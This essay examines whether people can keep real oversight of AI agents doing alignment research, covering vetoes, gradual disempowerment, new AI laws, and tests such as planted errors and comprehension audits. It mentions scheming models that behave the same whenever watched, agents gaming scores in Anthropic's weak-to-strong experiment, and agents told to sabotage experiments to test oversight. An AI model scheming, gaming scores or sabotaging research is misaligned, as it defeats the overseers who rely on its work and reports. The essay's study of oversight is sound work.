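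Choosing an aim takes little technical skill. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can sensibly want an AI system that doesn't deceive people. But agents can't work towards that aim until somebody decides what counts as deception, how to test for it and what score is good enough. Researchers needed expertise to make choices like these in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

An Illinois law of July 2026 shows how setting an aim can be separate from deciding how to apply it. The law concerns the risk that an advanced model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York's law sets the number at 100 people. A legislator can choose between 50 and 100 without knowing how AI works, but each developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether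 a model is capable of such harm. If an AI agent proposes that threshold, perhaps a score on a hacking test, it strongly influences how the legislators' aim is applied.

People could keep some control over this step by judging examples. A patient may be unable to define quality of life but can say which of two lives she would prefer. Similarly, an agent could show people cases that its proposed measure accepts and rejects, and they could object to the ones it gets wrong. This works for faults that are visible in the examples, but it wouldn't help much with scheming, because a scheming model and an honest one may behave identically in every case that people see.

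### What a veto is worth

A veto is useful only if its holder can tell when to use it and using it doesn't do too much harm. Suppose 2% of the results that agents submit are seriously flawed. Accepting a flawed result does 100 units of harm, and refusing one does none. The table gives the average harm per result under two assumptions about how much harm refusing a sound result does.

| Who decides | Refusing a sound result costs 10 | Refusing a sound result costs 50 |
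|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a veto | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The holder can't tell flawed from sound, so she accepts everything | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The holder refuses 60% of flawed results and 5% of sound ones | 1.29 | 3.25 |

The reviewer in the last row judges equally well in both columns. But about 80% of the results she refuses are sound, so when refusing a sound result carries a penalty of 50, she would do better never to veto anything.

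If accepting a flawed result did 10,000 units of harm, even a reviewer who couldn't tell flawed results from sound ones should use her veto, but she would have to veto everything. People who don't understand the research can therefore still stop all of it, but they can't stop the dangerous part while letting the rest continue, which most plans for automated alignment research require.

Refusing also becomes harder over time, because an organisation loses more by stopping its agents as it comes to rely on them. When OpenAI paused a form of training in July, the agents had left visible evidence, and the pause lasted two weeks. A two-year pause, on weaker evidence and with competitors still working, would be much harder to order.

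The British monarchy shows how long an unused veto can last. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. Monarchs kept the formal power because they stopped using it. They lost their real power partly through disuse and partly through conflict, since Parliament had fought one king and replaced another in the century before.

### Three people who rely on experts

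| Who | What they decide | What they need experts for | How they can discover a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient choosing a treatment | Which risks and side effects are worth accepting | The options and their chances of success | Her symptoms, or a second doctor |
| A minister | What a policy should achieve | Forecasts, drafting and carrying it out | Voters, journalists, courts and political opponents |
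| An organiser of an engine tournament | What kind of contest it should be | Judging how far ahead White is in a position | Counting the draws |

Organisers of chess engine tournaments are the most secure of the three. They pick openings that favour White so that fewer games are drawn. Any of the engines would beat them at chess, and they probably need one to estimate how far ahead White is. But they know they want fewer draws, and they can see whether they get them. Each engine also plays both sides of an opening, so a badly chosen one doesn't favour either engine.

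A patient has the same authority over her aims but much less ability to check the result. If a drug offers two more years of life with constant nausea, she is the best judge of whether that is worth it. She can feel the nausea, but she will never find out whether the drug lengthened her life. Doctors know the odds from trials on thousands of other patients, but nobody can run a comparable trial with thousands of releases of the next AI system.

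A government minister is the closest comparison to someone who directs AI research. Her officials choose which options to show her and how to describe them. She can reject them all, but then she has no policy. She keeps some control because people outside the department tell her things her officials would prefer to leave out. If the officials, journalists and opposition all got their analysis from the same AI model, she would lose much of that protection.

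So these people stay in charge mainly through information that their experts don't control, rather than through their own expertise. Someone who approves a safety assessment that agents wrote, based on tests that agents designed, has very little such information.

### The best case for relying on human authority

A machine may learn to predict what people want better than they can themselves, but whether the prediction is right still depends on the people. What they want also keeps changing. If a machine had perfectly learned the values of an average person in 1950 and pursued them ever since, it would now be working for aims that many people have rejected. Developers therefore can't collect human values once and leave the rest to the machine, so people keep a role however skilled it becomes.

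This is a strong reason for developers to keep asking people what they want. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask, or that the answer will change what the machines do.

Societies also have ways for people to govern experts whose work they don't understand. Competition lets customers compare experts or leave a bad one. In an audit, a second, independent expert inspects the first one's work. Liability makes experts pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. An injured patient needn't understand surgery to sue a surgeon, although she will probably need another surgeon to testify.

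*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies that have human owners and hold their own assets, as a way to handle liability for what AI agents do. One objection is that A-corps would hasten people's loss of power. The paper answers that the remedy is political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

These mechanisms work best when mistakes become visible and society can recover from them. Liability does little about a flaw that nobody traces to its source, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Competition between agents protects less if they run on similar models and make similar mistakes. Auditors could find flaws before they cause harm, but would face the same difficulties as other reviewers of alignment research.

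### How people could lose influence while keeping their formal powers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against relying on aims and vetoes. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

In their account, people influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaced most of that labour, institutions would lose much of their reason to serve people, and explicit controls might then weaken too.

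States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push other institutions the same way. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and countries may face the same pressure from rivals. Eventually, people could still vote and politicians could still formally decide, while AI systems advise on which laws to pass, draft them and interpret them.

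They also argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to correct one another. If people no longer earn wages, for instance, a government could tax AI profits and support them, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Limits on AI influence, such as mandatory human oversight, would probably be only "stopgaps", because the more burdensome such a rule is, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

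Kulveit and colleagues say that similar arguments could apply to research. An AI company today can't easily go ahead with a release if many of its researchers consider it dangerous and refuse to work on it. They can influence the decision because the company needs their labour, regardless of its safety policy. Once agents can do the work, the researchers may keep their seats on a review board but lose the ability to stop the project by leaving. The Illinois law protects employees who report violations, but this helps only while they still see enough of the work to know that something is wrong.

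*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the process could reinforce itself. An institution that treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck delegates more decisions to machines. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, and eventually to challenge them. This chain of events is plausible, but the paper is about an imagined future around 2049, so it can't show how strong each link is.

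### Answers to the argument

The most detailed answer is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper it discusses. It accepts that most people may lose influence, but doubts that everyone will. Even if human labour becomes worthless, people will by default still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax what AI systems earn. The likelier danger is therefore that a few people end up with nearly all the power. The notes give a rough estimate that this, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned machines.

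The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If a machine is more competent than people and its goals really are good for them, refusing to let it decide could be a serious mistake. If people lost influence gradually, they would also have time to react. The heads of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate.

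These are good objections to the claim that all people will lose power, but they assume that aligned, truthful advisers exist. That assumption may be reasonable in a debate about the long-term future of society. Here it would be circular, because automated alignment research is supposed to establish whether the machines are aligned and truthful. If people wrongly concluded that the machines were, they would hand over control for the reasons given in the notes and get none of the benefits.

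To try to strengthen the argument, the notes describe a world with about 20 leading AI companies. People there gradually come to prefer AI systems that play down long-term risks, and they dismiss more truthful systems as biased. Although each customer gets the adviser she wants, most are never warned about those risks.

*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* objects that critics tend to defend one part of society by relying on another. Each defense is reasonable by itself, since states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but all of these systems would depend less on people at the same time. This is a fair criticism of the hope that property rights will protect people, because somebody has to enforce those rights, and of the answer that people can always vote.

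*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the argument is too technologically deterministic. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself, but almost none in which people would notice and fight back. Jedlička expects major social conflict, which could redirect or reverse the process. Governments' recent statements about human control suggest that people won't stay passive. But the public can react only to what it sees, and a company could replace human judgement in its safety reviews without anyone outside knowing.

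The loss also has to be permanent to be as bad as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can keep formal authority without effective influence, but that this becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic way to regain that influence. A laboratory that had delegated its safety reviews for a year could probably reverse the decision while it still employed people who knew how to do them, but after ten years it might have no such people left.

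### What current rules and promises secure

Governments have made several commitments to human control, and most would allow at least some nominal oversight.

| Commitment | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Could a rubber stamp satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk AI system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the system's design would allow real oversight |
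| Illinois audits | An outside expert checks every year whether a large developer follows the law | Apply from January 2028 | Possibly, if the developer's own rules require only a signature |
| Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A proposal | No, but it binds nobody yet |
| US-Chinese understanding | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Announced, without details | Yes |

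The European Commission's *Article 14* covers much of what an overseer needs. The designers of a high-risk system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, bring it to a safe stop and "remain aware" of automation bias. But the article is mainly about the system's design. It doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors, and it sets no minimum time for their review.

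Awareness is a particularly weak protection. The doctors who followed ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses had just taken 20 hours of training on how to use AI critically. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and so doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule comes closer to requiring real work, but EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration and border control, where a wrong match could do great harm.

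None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for effective human oversight. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only bought time. Even then, Article 14 probably won't reach agents doing safety research inside an AI company, because the Act's list covers uses such as hiring and policing.

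The Illinois law does apply to the largest AI companies, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in advanced-model safety and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. This gives the public information that the company doesn't fully control, which none of the other commitments does yet.

But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and has adequate internal controls to ensure compliance. As Levi and colleagues describe it, the audit doesn't include a fresh judgement of whether a model is safe. If a company's safety framework required two people to sign each assessment, an auditor could confirm that they had signed without learning whether they had understood it. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of revenue for any company the audit rule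 covers, so a damaging report would probably worry most of them more than the fine.

Britain's proposal has the most demanding wording. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). One is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham hopes to reach the agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

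Nobody knows how to meet the first of those demands in full. The day before, the government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. In the same letter, the institute also warned that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A promise to keep control could still help if it committed governments to wait until such evidence exists, but the proposal doesn't include that commitment.

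China and the United States have promised less. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the same summit, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

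Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding may still be worth having, since two rivals that agree on a principle can later negotiate the details. But requiring humans to be "involved" is a very low standard. Either country could meet it by having an officer approve every target a machine proposed, however little time the officer had to look at each one.

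## Conditions for a lasting human part, and how to test them

The record of centaur teams, mathematicians and human reviewers suggests six conditions for a human part in research that lasts.

### Six conditions

A reviewer's judgement deserves weight in a joint decision only if she knows something the machine doesn't, or at least makes different mistakes. She loses this independence if she relies on the machine's account of its work. A laboratory can protect it by having her write down a conclusion from the raw data before she reads the machine's report.

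Another machine might supply this independence more cheaply. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. It concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and proposes using several reviewing agents, possibly built on different models. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) offers some support for combining reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about that, but he didn't test any human reviewers. So the need for an independent check doesn't guarantee people a role. The best reason to keep them involved is probably that they know what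 they want from the work.

Checking also has to take far less time than producing. If it takes a week to verify what an agent did in an hour, delegation saves little, and somebody will eventually shorten the verification. Whether a quick check exists depends mostly on the problem, but a laboratory can make agents' work easier to follow. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results. A monitoring model rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. A person could then read the paper instead of reconstructing the method from code, but had to trust the monitor's comparison.

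Even easy checks take time, and people need more of it as output grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code changes in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were commenting on changes with traces of AI use at 36% of the early 2024 rate per thousand lines, and on other changes at 46% of that rate. The drop is consistent with inattention, but better code would also need fewer comments. To give reviewers enough time, a laboratory can limit how much agents submit or reserve human review for the results that matter most.

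Reviewers must keep practising the skills they use to judge research, which gets harder as agents run more of the experiments. A laboratory could have each reviewer do some research without agents every month, and tell reviewers which faults they missed when reviewing work by other people and by agents.

A negative finding has to be able to stop the work, and the organisation has to be willing to accept the disruption. METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. A verdict like that counts as oversight only if it can delay or stop something. Stopping becomes more disruptive as a laboratory comes to depend on its agents, so it would help to decide in advance which findings should stop which work, and to keep an older system ready to take over.

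Finally, the weight given to people's judgments should depend on their measured reliability. If people can always overrule a good machine, they will eventually make its results worse, but if they never can, nobody will correct its mistakes in the cases they understand better. Meta already applies this principle to machines. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts some AI-written code into use without human review. For one large class of AI-written changes, the instructions that generate them must have led to no production incidents and few reversals or human rejections over the previous 60 days. When the instructions have an established safety record, the half of changes that a risk model rates safest can skip review. Otherwise, only the safest fifth can. A laboratory could keep the same kind of record on its reviewers.

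### Four fields compared

The scores below are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Condition | What decides it | Freestyle chess, 2006 | Correspondence chess now | Formalized mathematics | Automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information or errors | Mostly the problem | Yes: players knew engines' weaknesses and prepared openings | Barely: few signs that players see what engines miss | Yes, for the statement: people know which theorem they meant | Partly: people know their aims but often rely on agents' reports |
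| Checking far cheaper than producing | The problem | Partly: an engine could test an idea quickly, but the clock was running | No: refuting an engine's move can take days | Yes: a program checks the proof, leaving people the statement | Partly: a score is cheap to check, a safety assessment isn't |
| Review time keeps pace | The institution | Just about: one game at a time, at speed | Yes: 50 days for ten moves | Partly: yes for one short statement, no for hundreds | No: agents' output grows faster than reviewers' hours |
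| Reviewers keep practising | The institution | Yes: players tested engines and chose every move | Partly: they analyse constantly but often follow the engine | Yes, so far: experts have written definitions and proofs themselves | At risk: agents now run the experiments that taught reviewers |
| A finding can stop work at bearable cost | Both | Yes: rejecting a move cost only time | Yes: rejecting a move costs almost nothing | Yes: a faulty statement delays a paper | Uncertain: a two-week pause proved bearable, a long one might not |
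| Weight follows reliability | The institution | Partly: results were public, and entrants could let the engine play alone | No: the player decides, and nobody measures whether that helps | Mostly: the kernel judges proofs and people judge meaning | No: companies publish what agents do, but not reviewers' catch rates |

Correspondence chess players have all the time they need and can reject any move, yet they add almost nothing to the result. Changing the federation's rules would not restore their contribution, because they can find so little that the engines miss. Alignment reviewers have one advantage, since agents still make mistakes that people can recognise. But they fail some of the conditions, most of which their employers control. Even after fixing the ones it controls, a laboratory would still have to find out whether its reviewers had anything to add.

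### Taking people out of a random share of decisions

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, calls human oversight "another verification stage" whose reliability has to be established. The most direct way to establish it is a removal test, which replaces the reviewer with automatic approval for a random share of decisions.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran such a trial in social science. AI agents carried out studies from the research question to the draft paper. In some runs, a person had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. In others, the system continued without approval. Three experts then looked for critical failures.

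| Who processed the data | Failures with human approval | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code the AI wrote | 45% | 70% |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs. Combining the two rows gives 13 failures in 40 runs with people and 21 in 40 without, a difference of 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 40. The scoring also favoured the runs with people. If the person withheld a paper because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success, so someone who found a reason to refuse every paper would have had a perfect record. A laboratory that copies this design should also count the sound work that reviewers reject.

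In one of the refusals, the person's main contribution was to act on a warning from fixed code. The agents proposed to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers. This method requires both groups to have followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard test in the code showed that they hadn't. The AI reviewers at first treated this as a problem that a restricted sample might fix, but the person at the final stage declined to approve the paper.

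Software companies have removed reviewers on a larger scale. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company used an AI classifier to sort code changes by risk and allowed low-risk changes to go live without human review. Engineers later reversed none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed. Engineers could still ask for a review, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The company also decided beforehand what would end the trial, such as a reversal rate above three times the usual 1.7%.

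The trial seems to have improved the human review that remained. Reviewers went from 13 changes a week to about five, and they raised a security concern in 27% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6%. Still, the one change that caused an incident and had to be reverted was one that the classifier had marked as high risk and a person had approved.

Meta reports that changes handled by its system cause production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and that engineers reverse them a third as often. Because the system selects safe changes to handle, these rates are weak evidence of what human review would have added.

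Trials like these suit decisions that are frequent and reversible. If 2% of accepted results were seriously flawed with a reviewer and 4% without one, a laboratory would need about 1,100 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could collect these from choices such as which internal results to build on, but not from model releases, which are rare and too dangerous to approve at random.

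### Planting known errors

To test whether reviewers catch rare and serious faults, a laboratory has to insert errors into agents' work, tell the reviewers only that this sometimes happens, and count how many they catch. Whoever inserts the errors must keep a list so that none ends up in a real model.

If a reviewer misses a share *p* of such errors, and each is an independent trial, the chance that she catches all *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

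p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Errors planted | Upper limit on the miss rate if she catches all | If she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A team that catches all of 60 planted errors may therefore still be missing one in 20. To lower the limit to 1%, it has to catch about 300 without a miss. If ten reviewers each read ten items a week and one item in 20 contains a planted error, reaching 300 planted errors would take 60 weeks. The result would describe the team's average performance, not any one member's.

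These limits are too low if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 60 errors sit in six papers, ten in each, and a reviewer finds all the errors in a paper when she is concentrating and none when she isn't. She has then had, in effect, only six trials, and the upper limit is 39%. Kwon (2026) ran into this problem with AI code review in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. One version of the system made no errors in 178 claims, but the claims came from only eight cases, so Kwon declined to use the usual formula as an upper limit on the error rate.

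The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. AI models found nearly all of Litvak's first set, so he had to make the test harder, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded errors from subtle to blatant, about 180 in each of two fields, and most systems found more of the blatant ones. A laboratory that wanted a reassuring figure could get one by planting blatant errors.

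Researchers have mostly used this method on AI reviewers. *To Err Is Human* (2025), for instance, put 90 mistakes into 15 AI papers to see how many an automated checker would find. Testing people is more complicated because they find more errors when they expect them. A test in which half the papers contain an error will make reviewers look better than they are in their normal work. Regularly planting a few errors may keep reviewers alert, and it gives them practice they would otherwise lose. The laboratory would then have to keep planting errors for the measured detection rate to stay accurate.

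The main difficulty is that planted errors may not resemble the machine's own. People plant errors they can imagine, while the errors left in agents' work may be ones no person would think of. Litvak likewise says that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. So if reviewers miss many planted errors, that is strong evidence that review is failing, but catching them all is much weaker evidence that it works.

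Laboratories can narrow the gap by reusing faults that agents have actually produced, such as the ways they gamed the score in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. They can also have a model plant the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, assisted by agents, tries to find them. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment and reporting the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight catches. They rate the feasibility of this as only low to moderate, because the copy has to resemble the real workflow. Sabotage on request may also differ from sabotage that an agent carries out for its own reasons, and from ordinary mistakes.

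### Recording overrides and repeating judgements

It takes much less effort to record each time a reviewer overrules an agent and find out later who was right. Chan and colleagues propose a related record of defects in AI-written code and analyses, which would include what kind of human review each item had and when someone found the defect. According to TokenFeed, Anthropic has done something similar retrospectively and estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues people missed.

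An override record can't show whether a blocked release would have done harm, so the laboratory needs a separate panel to re-examine random samples of overrides and approvals. Small samples will leave the reviewer's accuracy uncertain. If the panel agrees with 26 of 40 overrides, the 95% interval for her accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%, so she may be doing no better than chance.

The panel will also make mistakes, and having people judge a sample of work again without seeing the earlier verdict measures how many. In a study of AI-written code, METR (2026) asked the maintainers of software projects whether they would accept a set of changes, including 47 by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47. METR therefore treats 68% as the human standard, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this correction,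 the AI's scores were about 24 percentage points lower than those an automated grader gave. Without the repeated judgements, some of the maintainers' inconsistency would have looked like a fault in the AI.

Reviewers can be consistent without judging papers correctly. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) used the NeurIPS experiment with two committees as its human baseline. An AI reviewer matched that baseline, with about 66% accuracy on recent papers, but this figure measures agreement with human verdicts, not whether the papers were good.

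A laboratory needs problems with known answers to find out whether people are right and whether their errors differ from the machine's. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that is too recent for the agents to have learned about. Non-experts would try to solve the problems with agents' help, in teams with different structures and methods of review, and experimenters would see which teams reached the correct result. The non-experts stand in for today's researchers facing a more capable AI. Chan and colleagues would add people-only and AI-only teams. They warn that a better result from a mixed team can't be used to judge oversight if the people and agents merely worked side by side.

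Such experiments would measure several of the conditions at once, but only on problems that someone has already solved. Deciding whether the next model is scheming may involve difficulties that did not arise in any completed project.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with "comprehension audits". Independent experts pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on the work has to wait. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. People who can't explain a project are unlikely to have checked it properly, though those who can may still have missed a flaw. Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company yet.

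### Whether the measures would survive competition

One objection is that all this slows research down, so a company in a race will drop it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that if one laboratory paused alone, this would only change who leads. Teams can drop such safeguards without a race, too. *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, from Atomic Object, describes a software team that made human review optional and agreed on some habits to keep it meaningful. Within a few weeks, the team had abandoned most of those habits, and people had stopped asking for reviewers even on the riskier changes.

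The tests take less time than the objection suggests. A reviewer who finds a planted error would have read the paper anyway. Seventeen 90-minute comprehension audits take about 26 hours of meetings, plus a good deal of preparation by the auditors. Tests can also save time by exposing review that achieves nothing. Vercel found that people had approved more than half of its code changes without a comment. After it stopped requiring those approvals, the average wait before a change went live fell from 29 hours to 11.

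But this answer works best when the test favours removing people. A company has good reason to act on a trial in which nothing went wrong without reviewers, and much less reason to act on one showing that it needs 50 more. Vercel's result also concerned low-risk changes that engineers could reverse. In safety reviews, where a fault may occur once in thousands of decisions, the same reasoning could lead a company to remove reviewers just before a fault they were needed to catch.

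Companies can commit themselves to some extent by fixing the required catch rate before a test, as Vercel did with its limits on reversals, but they can also undo those commitments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has rewritten two of its safety thresholds, and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hasn't done so.

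Bodkin and colleagues think an outside mandate that binds all competitors would be the strongest protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, but neither has promised to let them test whether staff understand the work. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 could help a little. If a developer's safety framework required it to plant errors and publish how many its reviewers missed, an auditor could check that the developer had done this, and a competitor couldn't gain much by quietly skipping the test.
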